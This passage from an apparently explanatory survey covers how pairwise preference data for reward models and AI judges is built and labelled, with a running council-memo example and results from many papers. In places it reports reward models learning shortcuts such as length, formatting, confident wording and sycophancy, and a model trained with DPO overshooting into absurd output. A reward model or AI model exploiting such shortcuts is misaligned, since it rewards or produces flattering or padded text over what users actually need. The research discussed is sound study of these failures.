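| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.3 → 61.9 | 5–53% | 62–81% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 28.0 → 72.8 | 28–64% | 73–86% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 50.2 → 76.6 | 50–75% | 77–88% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 69.7 → 82.7 | 70–85% | 83–91% |

The two ranges don't overlap for the 1.5B model, so its ordinary accuracy rose by at least 9 points. Most of its gain may have come from more consistent answers, but it also got better at picking papers.

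The ranges for the 30B model overlap, so its strict scores don't prove that its accuracy also improved, though it probably did. Its accuracy could have stayed the same only if nearly all its failures before training came from changing its answer when the papers were swapped, and nearly all its failures afterwards came from picking the loser in both orders. If mistakes in the two orders were independent, ordinary accuracy would be the square root of the strict score and would have risen from 83% to 91%. Publishing how often each model picked the loser in both orders would settle the question.

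Consistency still matters, because a judge whose verdict depends on the order of the papers gives noisy rewards. But swapping the papers tests only one kind of consistency. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that AI judges changed their preferences between research ideas when the same question was reworded in a logically equivalent way. Those judges scored only 0.53 to 0.61 when they compared pairs of ideas.

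### Topic, fame and fashion

*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) objects that citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the prestige of the journal and the authors' connections. *From Newborn to Impact* (2025) adds "topic hotness" as another influence, since work in a growing area gains citations faster. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) examined which of a language model's internal features help predict citations. Some of these features indicate that a paper surveys earlier work, and others that it mentions a particular technology, which may be in fashion.

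Predicting citations may not take much scientific judgment either. *MIRAI* (2026) describes earlier work that classified papers by impact with 80% accuracy from titles and abstracts alone. It also notes that asking a large language model seems to add little to simpler methods based on text embeddings.

Matching the two papers on field and date deals with part of the objection, because neither can win by being in a larger field or having had longer to collect citations. But a paper may still win because its topic is the most fashionable in its subcategory.

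The effect of fame on citations is harder to remove. Scientific Judge isn't given the authors' names, so it can't favour famous authors directly. But if a famous laboratory's mediocre paper collects more citations than a better paper, the mediocre one is still labelled the winner. From many such pairs, the judge could learn to favour the subjects and phrasing typical of famous laboratories.

Tong and colleagues ran two further tests to address this. One has 541 pairs in which both papers involve the same computer science professor and appeared in the same quarter and subcategory. The other has 245 pairs with closely related titles and abstracts, as measured by text embeddings. Training still raised the 4B and 30B models' scores by 8.3 to 11.8 points, so the models had learned to do more than recognize broad topics or well-known professors.

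These tests don't rule out every other explanation. One of the professor's papers may have a more famous co-author or have appeared in a better journal, and a survey can cover the same topic as an experiment. The online-attention result shows that the judge's training carries over to a different outcome, but that outcome is publicity, and the judge would also do well on it if it had learned what gets noticed.

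This matters when a developer uses the judge to decide which research is better, but not when the goal is to predict citations, because then the label is exactly right. Tong and colleagues used the 4B judge to train Scientific Thinker, a model that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up idea. For each paper, the model wrote eight ideas and the judge compared every pair of them. Each idea's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won.

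A panel of three AI models preferred the trained 30B Thinker's ideas to those of the original model 81.5% of the time. When the judge was the 4B model without citation training, the figure was 73.0%, so much of the improvement didn't depend on the citation pairs. The panel predicted which idea would be cited more, the same question the judge had answered during training. Nobody has carried out the ideas to see whether they work.

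Abstracts also often give a paper's results, which nobody has when choosing what to work on. The task looks much harder without the results. In one small test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 tried to rank 38 papers on using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations. All three did poorly when they saw only a paragraph on each paper's central idea, with the results removed. Gemini's ranking had a correlation of 0.525 with the true one when it could read the introductions and methods, which often hint at how well an idea worked.

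### Reviewers' scores and journal decisions

Reviewers' scores arrive sooner than citations and come from people whose job was to read the paper. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used them in *SoundnessBench* to label research proposals as sound or unsound. A proposal is sound if its planned experiments could properly test its hypothesis. The researchers selected 1,099 of 35,209 ICLR submissions, choosing those whose reviewers were reasonably confident and agreed closely about soundness. They labeled a submission sound if its average soundness score was 3 or more and unsound if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest. A model then extracted each paper's hypothesis and experimental plan, leaving out the results.

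The reviewers had seen those results, however. As a check, 12 machine learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The percentages that Ho and colleagues report imply that these judgments matched the reviewers' labels on 260 proposals, or 80%. The mismatches mostly went one way:

| Reviewers' label, from the full paper | Judged sound from the plan | Judged unsound from the plan |
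|---|---|---|
| High soundness (119 proposals) | 69 | 50 |
| Low soundness (208 proposals) | 17 | 191 |

Good results may have reassured the reviewers about designs that look doubtful in advance. The extracted plans may also have lacked details that made the full papers convincing. In either case, labels based on finished papers can be wrong for someone choosing between proposals.

In SoundnessBench, 12 AI models judged one proposal at a time and were far too lenient, approving on average 74.0% of the low-soundness proposals. A stricter prompt, with instructions to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, cut this to 19.9%, but it also cut approval of high-soundness proposals from 91.8% to 36.2%. Comparing proposals would avoid the need to choose a threshold for approval, as it does with strict and lenient raters. Ho and colleagues didn't test this, but a developer could by pairing high-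 and low-soundness proposals from the same year and research area.

Gong and colleagues used journal decisions instead. They sorted journals in eight social sciences into four tiers and trained models to predict a paper's tier from a short pitch that gave its question and theory but no methods or results. They also gave pairs of pitches to a version of GPT-4.1 trained on management papers. It picked the pitch for the paper in the higher-tier journal in 84.3% of 300 pairs, compared with 76.0% before training.

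When 48 journal editors and editorial board members sorted management pitches into the four tiers, they were right 36.2% of the time, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. The best trained model reached 59.2%. This shows that the model is better at predicting where papers appear, but not necessarily at judging ideas. The people who chose papers for the journals had also seen the methods and results, and they may favour certain subjects.

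Labels from journal decisions also go out of date. A model trained on management papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on papers from after June 2025, while the same model trained on more recent papers scored 58.3%. The version trained on older papers predicted the top tier about 50% too often, apparently because journals had become more selective.

### Experimental results as labels

Some outcomes are much closer to the goal. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards that list AI methods' scores on a benchmark. Each pair has a research goal taken from the benchmark and descriptions of two methods, with their results removed. The winner is the method that scored higher.

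An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these pairs picked the winner 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version trained by reinforcement learning to reason before choosing picked the winner 71.35% of the time. Gong and colleagues also found that training a model to give the label directly worked better than training it to reason first.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes similar work with 6,000 training pairs. Without special training, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than guessing. The winner in each pair was the idea that did better across several benchmarks. Mule and colleagues used a separate goal for each benchmark because an idea can win on one and lose on another, just as each version of the flood memo wins for a different reader.

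Even these labels reflect more than the quality of the idea. Methods on a leaderboard come from different teams, and one may have won because its team had more computing power or a newer base model. The descriptions can also be wrong. Mule and colleagues checked the model-written descriptions in their test set against the original papers and found that about 4% were incomplete and 8% contained errors. They corrected or removed these, but the training set is too large to check this way and probably has similar faults.

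For council memos, a comparable outcome might be whether the councillor had to ask for missing information before voting. This is closer to the goal than how often officials quoted the memo, but it also depends on the councillor, because a careful one will ask more questions than a careless one. Matching the pairs by councillor, as well as by subject and date, would help control for this.

### Whose taste?

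Outcome labels usually combine many people's reactions into one verdict. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how far individual researchers differ from such a verdict. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare 25 pairs of proposals each. They used 15 of each researcher's pairs to adapt an evaluator to that person and the other 10 to test it.

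The evaluator first scores each proposal on six criteria, including novelty, generality and importance. It then predicts a preference by weighting the differences between the two proposals' scores. The starting weights come from labels based on later outcomes. Three AI models picked the winners after seeing evidence such as citations, reader votes on the website SciRate and whether other researchers had adopted the method. The 15 comparisons then adjust the weights for each researcher and can add rules for particular kinds of proposal.

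| Evaluator | Score on the researchers' held-out pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with the researcher's 15 comparisons in its prompt | 0.479 |
| Outcome-based weights, not adapted | 0.680 |
| Outcome-based weights, adapted to each researcher | 0.693 |
| Scientific Judge as the starting point, then adapted | 0.644 |

As in Scientific Judge's tests, a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the two documents swapped places, and pairs on which the researcher felt more confident counted for more. The test had only 70 pairs, so adapting the weights gained the equivalent of about one pair, and starting with Scientific Judge lost about three. Scientific Judge also worked from titles, abstracts and dates, while the main evaluator used the full proposals.

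The researchers' disagreements are clearer than the differences between evaluators. Two of the researchers judged the same ten pairs and chose opposite winners in five. An evaluator that gives everyone the same verdict can match only one of them on each disputed pair, so it can match at most 75% of their 20 choices. Adapting the evaluator raised its matches with the first researcher from four pairs to eight, but lowered its matches with the second from seven to six.

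## How different should the two documents be?

Several of the datasets described so far leave out closely matched pairs. SciJudgeBench requires a minimum gap in citations, and TASTE keeps only preferences with a gap of at least two points. Chen and colleagues kept only pairs on which a large model agreed with the original label, which probably removed many closely matched pairs along with the mislabelled ones. These filters make the labels more reliable, but they may also discard the pairs from which an evaluator would learn the most.

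Suppose a developer pairs the full flood-barrier memo with a copy that omits the cost. Nearly any judge will correctly pick the full memo, but an evaluator that already checks for costs learns little from the pair. If the copy omits only the yearly maintenance bill, the evaluator can learn a finer distinction. But more judges will overlook the omission, so more of the labels will be wrong.

In *Curriculum-RLAIF*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) checked how the reliability of labels changes with the gap between the two documents. They used OpenAI's summarization data, in which people had rated their confidence in each choice from 1 to 9. When Llama-3.3-70B labelled the same pairs, it was less accurate on those where people had been less confident. Some of that drop may reflect mistakes by the people, who were also less reliable on pairs they found hard.

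### How much one comparison tells

Comparing evenly matched documents gives the most precise estimate of their score difference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each comparison provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of Fisher information, a measure of that precision, where *p* is the chance that the better document wins. This is 0.25 for equal documents and about 0.045 when the true scores differ by 3. After 100 comparisons of two equal documents, the estimated difference has a standard error of 0.2. Reaching the same precision for documents that differ by 3 would take about 550 comparisons.

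This seems to favour close pairs, but a developer training a reward model wants to know what makes documents good, not just how far apart two of them are. How much a pair helps with that also depends on how much the documents' features differ, so *Reviving The Classics* (2025) uses Fisher information about the feature weights to choose pairs for people to label. With one feature, the information about its weight is *p*(1 − *p*) times the square of the difference in that feature.

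Suppose each decision-relevant fact adds exactly 1 to a memo's true score, and two memos differ in nothing else.

| Extra facts in the better memo | Chance that it wins | Information about the score difference | Information about the value of a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.007 | 0.17 |

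The best pairs for teaching a model the value of a fact have a moderate gap, with the better memo winning about nine times in ten. A model can't learn that value from two memos with the same number of facts, even if they are evenly matched. Close pairs are more useful when the two memos have different strengths. If one gives the cost and the other gives the flood risk, the label helps show which fact matters more to the councillor.

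### Errors that follow the model and errors that don't

Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges sometimes prefer the worse document. Suppose they pick the better of two similar memos only 60% of the time. Four labels in ten are then wrong, but a model fitted to many such labels correctly estimates the difference between the memos' scores as ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The wrong labels don't distort this estimate because they occur at the rate the model predicts for memos this close.

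Suppose a judge picks the better memo when it has at least two more relevant facts, but otherwise picks the longer one. The labels on wide pairs then train the evaluator to reward relevant facts, while the labels on close pairs train it only to reward length. Collecting more close pairs makes the evaluator worse, so the formula's advice is reversed. Real judges are rarely this extreme, but many people probably fall back on length, polish or a familiar style when they can't see a difference that matters.

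Judges may also be less attentive to pairs that look alike. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the chance *p* that a judge picks the first document as sigmoid(*η* + *βΔ*), where *Δ* is the true score difference, *β* is the judge's attention and *η* is a fixed leaning towards one answer. The information in a label is *β*² times *p*(1 − *p*), so halving the attention cuts the information to a quarter. If a judge's attention falls to 0.4 on an evenly matched pair, the label carries 0.04 units, slightly less than a fully attentive judge's label on a pair whose scores differ by 3. You can't tell from the labels on a single pair whether the gap is small or the judge is inattentive, because both produce verdicts near 50–50.

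### Training on close pairs

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) tested whether close pairs make better training data. They scored each answer by how much more likely DPO training had made a Llama model to produce it, and used the difference between the two scores to estimate how close the pair was. They then trained reward models with 2 billion parameters on the 10% of pairs with the smallest differences, on a random 10%, and on the full dataset. The table shows the models' overall scores on RewardBench.

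| Dataset | Pairs in full dataset | Closest 10% | Random 10% | Full dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 |
| Skywork | 77,000 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 |

Close pairs beat random pairs on every dataset, but the full dataset was best on three of the four. On SHP and Skywork, the gains over random pairs were largest in the Chat Hard category, where they exceeded 11 points. But close pairs gave lower reasoning scores than random pairs on three of the datasets. On Skywork, the closest pairs gave a reasoning score of 61.4, compared with 83.5 for the full dataset.

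The selection also includes pairs that aren't close. Qi and colleagues sorted pairs by the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, from lowest to highest, so any pair whose labelled loser scored higher came first. Some of those pairs are mislabelled, and the scoring model misjudged others. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the value of close pairs from the value of pairs that an existing model misjudges.

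Discarding all close pairs would also remove a lot of training data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) defines a pair's difficulty as the difference between its two ratings, and finds small differences throughout UltraFeedback and another popular dataset.

### Three sets of pairs from the same rankings

A cleaner way to vary the gap is to make different pairs from the same human judgments. Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) did this in *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* for role play, in which a chatbot speaks as a fictional character. Trained annotators ranked five replies to the same message, and the researchers turned about 35,000 of these rankings into pairs in three ways. Pairing only neighbours in the ranking gave about 140,000 pairs. Pairing the best and worst replies with all the others gave about 220,000, and using every possible pair gave about 290,000.

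They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on each set with the same settings. Training on neighbours never stabilised. With the best-and-worst pairs, accuracy improved quickly and then fluctuated, while with all the pairs it rose for two passes through the data and dipped slightly in the third. Both larger sets gave better results than neighbours alone.

The larger sets contain no extra human judgments, since the neighbour pairs already determine the whole ranking. What changes is how hard training pushes on each reply. If all five replies start with the same score, each pair pushes its winner up by 0.5 and its loser down by 0.5. Adding up the pushes gives:

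| Pairs made from one ranking | Number | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | 4 | +0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Best and worst against the rest | 7 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| All | 10 | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

When training uses only neighbouring pairs, each middle reply wins one pair and loses another, so its pushes cancel. The top and bottom replies receive only a quarter of the push they get from the other sets. This fits Ding and colleagues' explanation that the training signals from neighbour pairs were weak and too local to establish the overall order.

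Bad labels probably contributed too. Ding and colleagues note that even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five replies. When the researchers removed uncertain pairs using majority votes and a second check, training became steadier with both of the larger sets. Several experts then rechecked the best and worst replies in the uncertain groups, and adding back the confirmed pairs improved the results again.

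Their final reward model picked the right reply in 88.3% of pairs on their own benchmark, compared with 70.6% for the best existing open model. That lead is weak evidence about how to choose gaps, because they also trained the final model on cleaned labels and several other datasets. The comparison of the three sets is more relevant, although the neighbour set was also the smallest.

### A wide gap is not the same as many differences

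Developers sometimes call a pair "close" when the documents look alike, and sometimes when they are about equally good. A pair is often close in one sense but not the other. A memo and a copy with the wrong cost figure look almost identical, but the copy could badly mislead the councillor. Two complete memos by different officials may be equally useful but share hardly any sentences.

The best pairs would seem to combine a clear difference in quality with few irrelevant differences. Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, turned this idea into a measure called the distance-calibrated reward margin:

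DCRM = (sigmoid(*r*) − 0.5) / (*e* + *g* + 1).

Here *r* is the winner's score minus the loser's according to an existing reward model. The edit distance, *e*, is the number of word fragments that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one answer into the other, and *g* is the difference between the log probabilities that the model about to be trained gives to the two answers. In the paper's datasets, *r* averaged between 0.01 and 0.04. For values this small, the top of the fraction is roughly *r*/4, so doubling the score difference has about the same effect on DCRM as halving the distance.

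Huang and Goyal compared three common kinds of dataset by training chatbots on them with DPO. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last column gives the length-corrected win rate against a version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of user requests. Before DPO, the model scored 12.6%.

| Source of the answers | How the winner was chosen | Edit distance | Score difference | DCRM (× 100,000) | AlpacaEval |
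|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Best and worst of five, by reward model | 427 | 0.028 | 4.54 | 22.4% |
| Two other models | Reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 1.13 | 14.1% |
| The same two models | Stronger model always wins | 542 | 0.010 | 0.43 | 13.3% |

Always choosing the stronger model's answer as the winner even lowered the win rate before length correction, from 10.4% to 9.0%. The trained model used more emojis, which were also more common in the winning answers.

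Across a wider set of datasets, DCRM correlated at 0.59 with improvement on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone. Its correlation with improvement was 0.49 on another chat benchmark, Arena-Hard, but only 0.20 on MT-Bench. These correlations could partly reflect where the answers came from. Answers that a model wrote itself tend to be close together, but they may also make better training data because they contain the model's own mistakes.

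Re-pairing a fixed pool of answers is a better test. Huang and Goyal took several answers from each of two models and chose the pair with either the largest score difference or the highest DCRM. Choosing by DCRM raised the AlpacaEval result from 16.2% to 16.8% for Llama-2, from 21.7% to 24.5% for a small Llama-3.2 model, and from 24.4% to 26.1% for a small Gemma model. Accounting for distance therefore helped, though not by much for Llama-2.

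Dropping the score difference from the formula and pairing Llama-2's answers by minimum distance alone lowered its result from 22.4% to 14.8%. Such similar answers have few useful differences as well as few irrelevant ones.

DCRM and Fisher information favor almost opposite kinds of pairs. For a given model, Fisher information is highest when the two documents have similar scores but very different features, while DCRM is highest when the texts are similar but their scores are far apart. The Fisher information formula assumes that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that, given enough pairs, the evaluator can work out which of many differences matter. DCRM is designed for cases where the evaluator, or the chatbot, is likely to learn the wrong difference, which is probably the greater danger when the dataset is small and its labels are uncertain.

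### Choosing pairs by the kind of flaw

A large score difference is also more useful when it comes from something that matters. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) built pairs to train a model that answers questions about images. For each question, they had AI models write a checklist that separated essential points from additional ones and gave each a weight from 1 to 3. The model being trained then wrote 32 answers, and an AI judge scored each one against the checklist.

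The winner had to receive full credit on all the essential points, except that one could receive partial credit. The loser had to miss an essential point completely or receive only partial credit on at least two. The total scores had to differ by at least 5, and the researchers kept the four pairs with the largest differences for each question. No answer could appear in more than two pairs.

With all these rules, the trained model averaged 61.0 on the researchers' own benchmark. Choosing at random among pairs that differed by at least 5 gave 60.8, and choosing the pairs with the smallest differences above that minimum gave 60.0. So once every pair had a clear gap, making the gap as wide as possible helped little or not at all.

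The other rules mattered more. Without the limit on reusing answers, the score fell to 59.3, perhaps because the model learned the peculiarities of a few frequently repeated answers. Without the requirements about essential points, it fell to 58.4. A council memo could similarly lose many points for missing headings and captions and still be just as useful for the vote, so the developer would do better to require that the losing memo lack something the councillor needs.

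### Weak documents can still make useful pairs

The gap in quality between the two documents also matters separately from how good the better one is. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) call this gap the delta. They trained language models on pairs in which neither answer was better than what the model could already write.

The paper's simplest experiment used the number of bold section headings as a stand-in for quality. A small Llama model normally wrote 5.9 headings per answer. Training it to imitate answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, while pairs in which both answers had three headings had almost no effect. The model had learned from the pairs whether to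 write more or fewer headings, but not how many to write.

The method also improved general ability. Geng and colleagues trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training it on the original Tülu 3 dataset, which used much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o, gave 63.0. GPT-4o agreed that the larger Qwen model's answer was better in 80.5% of pairs. Using GPT-4o's labels for the pairs instead gave 62.9, so the noisier labels based on size did no measurable harm overall.

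One experiment paired answers from seven sizes of Qwen model in all 21 combinations and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 1 to 5. The trained model's performance improved as the average gap between the paired answers' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. Training on pairs from the 72-billion-parameter model and either the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one made the model worse than it was before training. The gaps in those pairs were small, but both answers were also far better than the model's own. DPO made both answers less likely in these cases, which may have trained the model away from good answers.

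Geng and colleagues also proved that the method can work for logistic regression. A student classifier learns to prefer a stronger teacher's answers to a weaker teacher's, and both teachers may be worse than the student. Each classifier is a list of weights, and its accuracy depends on the angle between those weights and the ideal ones. Subtracting the weaker teacher's normalized weights from the stronger teacher's leaves a direction that points partly towards the ideal. The student improves if this useful part outweighs any effect of the teachers' errors reinforcing its own, and if training stops before it learns too many of those errors. With many weights, unrelated errors rarely point in the same direction. Language models may share more errors, because they often learn from the same text.

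These experiments trained models that write text, not evaluators. The basic idea should carry over to evaluators, because a reward model learns from the difference between two documents and never has to imitate the better one. A council could use pairs of mediocre memos, as long as one is better in a way that matters. The danger of overshooting should carry over too. If a reward model learns from weak memos that three facts are better than two, it may give its highest score to a memo with eighty. The harm that Geng and colleagues found from training on pairs of very strong answers may not carry over, because reward models don't learn by making good answers less likely.

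### Mixing gaps and starting with the easy pairs

Lin and colleagues tested reward models on mixtures of pairs with wide and narrow gaps in quality. Their easy pairs came from Yang and colleagues' method of contrasting prompts. Their hard pairs contained two ordinary answers to the same prompt, labelled by Llama-3.3-70B. For intermediate pairs, they matched an ordinary answer with a deliberately good or bad one, and assumed that the good one was better than the ordinary answer and the bad one worse. When the 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the answers, GPT-4o's judgments contradicted that assumption in 4% to 9% of these pairs.

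The researchers trained each reward model on the same number of pairs, then used it to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred each chatbot's answers to those of the original Llama-3-8B.

| Pairs used to train the reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy only | 85% | 88% | 81% |
| Hard only | 88% | 90% | 85% |
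| Easy and hard, with the share of hard pairs rising | 86% | 91% | 88% |
| Easy, intermediate, then hard | 93% | 95% | 92% |
| The same stages in a random order | 86% | 87% | 85% |
| The same stages from hard to easy | 80% | 82% | 81% |

The hard pairs gave better results than the easy ones, even though their labels were less reliable. The best results came from training on the full mixture, starting with easy pairs and ending with hard ones. Reversing that order gave worse results than training on hard pairs alone, possibly because the reward model ended its training on crude distinctions. Finishing with hard pairs also prepares the reward model for reinforcement learning, where it has to judge ordinary answers that often differ only slightly.

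None of these arrangements shuffles all the individual pairs together, as developers usually do, so part of the advantage may come from avoiding a bad order rather than finding an especially good one. Strict sorting doesn't seem necessary. Lin and colleagues also tested other methods that sorted the same mixed data by estimated score difference. The results were about as good as those from their own method, which had a wider range of score differences in each stage.

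The complexity of the prompt also affects how difficult a pair is. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sorts pairs by both prompt complexity and how close the two documents are, and tries different routes from the easiest combination to the hardest. Two drafts of a simple memo about replacing a bus shelter might be nearly equal, while one of two drafts about a complicated pension scheme might be obviously wrong.

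For the council memos, a developer could begin with pairs that are nearly identical except that one copy lacks the cost or another essential fact. The next stage could use subtler flaws, such as an old estimate or a missing maintenance bill. The last could use pairs of real drafts that are similar in quality, but only if several officials independently chose the same winner. Before adopting this order, the developer should train a second evaluator on the same pairs in random order and compare the two evaluators on real drafts kept out of the training data.

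## Does the evaluator learn the goal or a shortcut?

People who pick the better of two documents may weigh accuracy, safety, clarity and politeness all at once. Oprea and Bâra (2026) point out in *Preference learning in shades of gray* that the evaluator receives only the final choice, which makes it hard for it to learn which quality decided it. The evaluator can therefore learn to favor any feature that is more common in winners than in losers.

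In the earlier three-feature example, the two memos had the same length, so the weight on length didn't change. If Memo A instead has five pages, its features are (3, 5, 1) for relevant facts, pages and errors, while Memo B's are still (1, 2, 1). The first update is 0.1 × 0.5 × (2, 3, 0) = (0.1, 0.15, 0), so length gains more weight than the facts the councillor needs. With these weights, a padded five-page memo with one relevant fact scores 0.85, while a two-page memo with three relevant facts scores 0.6. The model therefore ranks the worse memo higher, even though the training label was correct.

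Some shortcuts come from how a developer constructed the pairs, but pairs of real documents contain shortcuts too. *DynaCF* (2026) lists length, formatting, confident wording and stock phrases as typical examples.

### Why more pairs may not help

However many pairs are added, a shortcut can remain if they all follow the same pattern. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) describe two ways this happens in *Selective Tie Learning*. In the example above, winners are longer on average, so training rewards length directly. Length can also gain weight when winners and losers have the same average length, if differences in length correlate with differences in something that matters.

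Suppose that in half the pairs the winner has three more facts and is one page longer, and in the other half it has one more fact and is one page shorter. The length differences cancel, so the first update raises only the weight on facts. The model then ranks the three-fact pairs more confidently, so they affect later updates less than the one-fact pairs do. Because the winner is shorter in the one-fact pairs, the weight on length becomes negative. If training continued indefinitely, an extra page would lower a memo's score as much as an extra fact raised it. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) also warns that cancelling the average difference in style leaves this kind of correlation in place.

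If judges cared only about the facts and chose winners at exactly the odds the Bradley-Terry model predicts, enough labels would bring the weight on length back to zero, but real judges rarely match those odds so closely.

### Why ordinary tests miss shortcuts

Developers usually test an evaluator on pairs held back from training. These come from the same source as the training pairs, so they tend to contain the same shortcuts. If the longer memo wins in 80% of a council's pairs, an evaluator that only counts pages will score about 80% on the held-back pairs, which looks like a good result.

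One simple check is to split the held-back pairs by whether the longer memo won. The page counter will be right on every pair won by the longer memo and wrong on all the others. A better evaluator may also do somewhat worse on pairs won by the shorter memo, since some of those may be harder or mislabelled, but a very large gap suggests that it is relying on length.

Public benchmarks can have the same problem. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for features that predict the label. In one subset, nine of the ten strongest predictors were features such as length and formatting, rather than particular words. In the safety subset, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly wherever they appeared. Refusing a harmful request is often right, so this isn't purely a shortcut, but an evaluator could learn to look for an apology without learning which requests are harmful.

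### Separating content from style

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench*, a test in which style can't predict the winner. For each of 1,327 prompts, they obtained a correct answer and an incorrect one, usually from the same model, GPT-4o. They checked the mathematics and code answers automatically and had people check the chat answers. GPT-4o then produced three versions of each answer: a concise one, a detailed one in plain text, and a detailed one with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

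Comparing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine pairs per prompt, at three levels of difficulty:

| | Incorrect, concise | Incorrect, detailed | Incorrect, formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The more elaborate answer is correct in the easy pairs and incorrect in the hard pairs. An evaluator that judged only content would do about equally well on easy, normal and hard pairs. One that always picked the more elaborate answer would score 100% on easy pairs and 0% on hard ones, and would have to guess on normal ones.

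In one of the benchmark's examples, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and 4.47 to a copy that wrongly said "entanglement". Adding a clause to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, a much larger change than the mistake had caused.

The table shows percentages of pairs judged correctly. The 2025 results come from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

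| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The first model had the best average of the nearly 40 that Liu and colleagues tested, yet it did worse than guessing on the hard pairs. SOLAR did better on hard pairs than on easy ones, so it apparently favoured plainer answers. A high score on hard pairs is therefore not enough to show that an evaluator ignores style. The best 2025 model has nearly closed the gap between easy and hard pairs, at least for the two kinds of style that the benchmark varies.

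Liu and colleagues also checked whether the benchmark predicts how well a reward model works in training. Across several tasks, the correlation between reward models' scores on the benchmark and the performance of chatbots trained with them was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. The comparison included only four reward models, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

### Shortcuts that remain

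An evaluator can do well on RM-Bench and still have other biases. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, three of them from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family. For school mathematics problems, they compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length, then with a version of the correct answer expanded to about 480 words. An older model hardly distinguished right from wrong when the lengths were similar, but often picked the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models did the opposite and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

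All five models also preferred confident wording. When the researchers began a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models preferred the confident one, though the hedged one is less misleading.

Fein and colleagues tried to reduce these biases without retraining by using contrast pairs in the interpretability sense mentioned at the start. They computed the average difference in the reward model's activations between matched texts, such as hedged and direct versions of the same answer. They removed the direction of that difference from the activations before the model calculated its score. This reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and answer position, but it didn't work well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for the bias toward particular language models'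 prose. Those two biases don't seem to lie along a single direction.

### Three kinds of pair that correct a shortcut

A developer can also add training pairs that separate the goal from the shortcut. A minimal pair contains two documents that differ only in something the goal asks for, such as two memos of equal length, one of which leaves out the cost. A style-only pair has the same content in two styles and is labeled a tie. A goal-reversal pair shows the same two documents under two goals, with a different winner for each.

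The simple reward model shows what each one does. It starts with the weights it learned from the five-page memo, 0.1 for facts and 0.15 for pages, and takes one more training step.

| Next training example | Change in weight on facts | Change in weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| The same pair again | +0.069 | +0.103 |
| Minimal pair: two more facts, same length | +0.090 | 0 |
| Style-only pair: same facts, three more pages | 0 | −0.033 |
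| Goal-reversal pair: the original memos under both goals | −0.063 | −0.094 |

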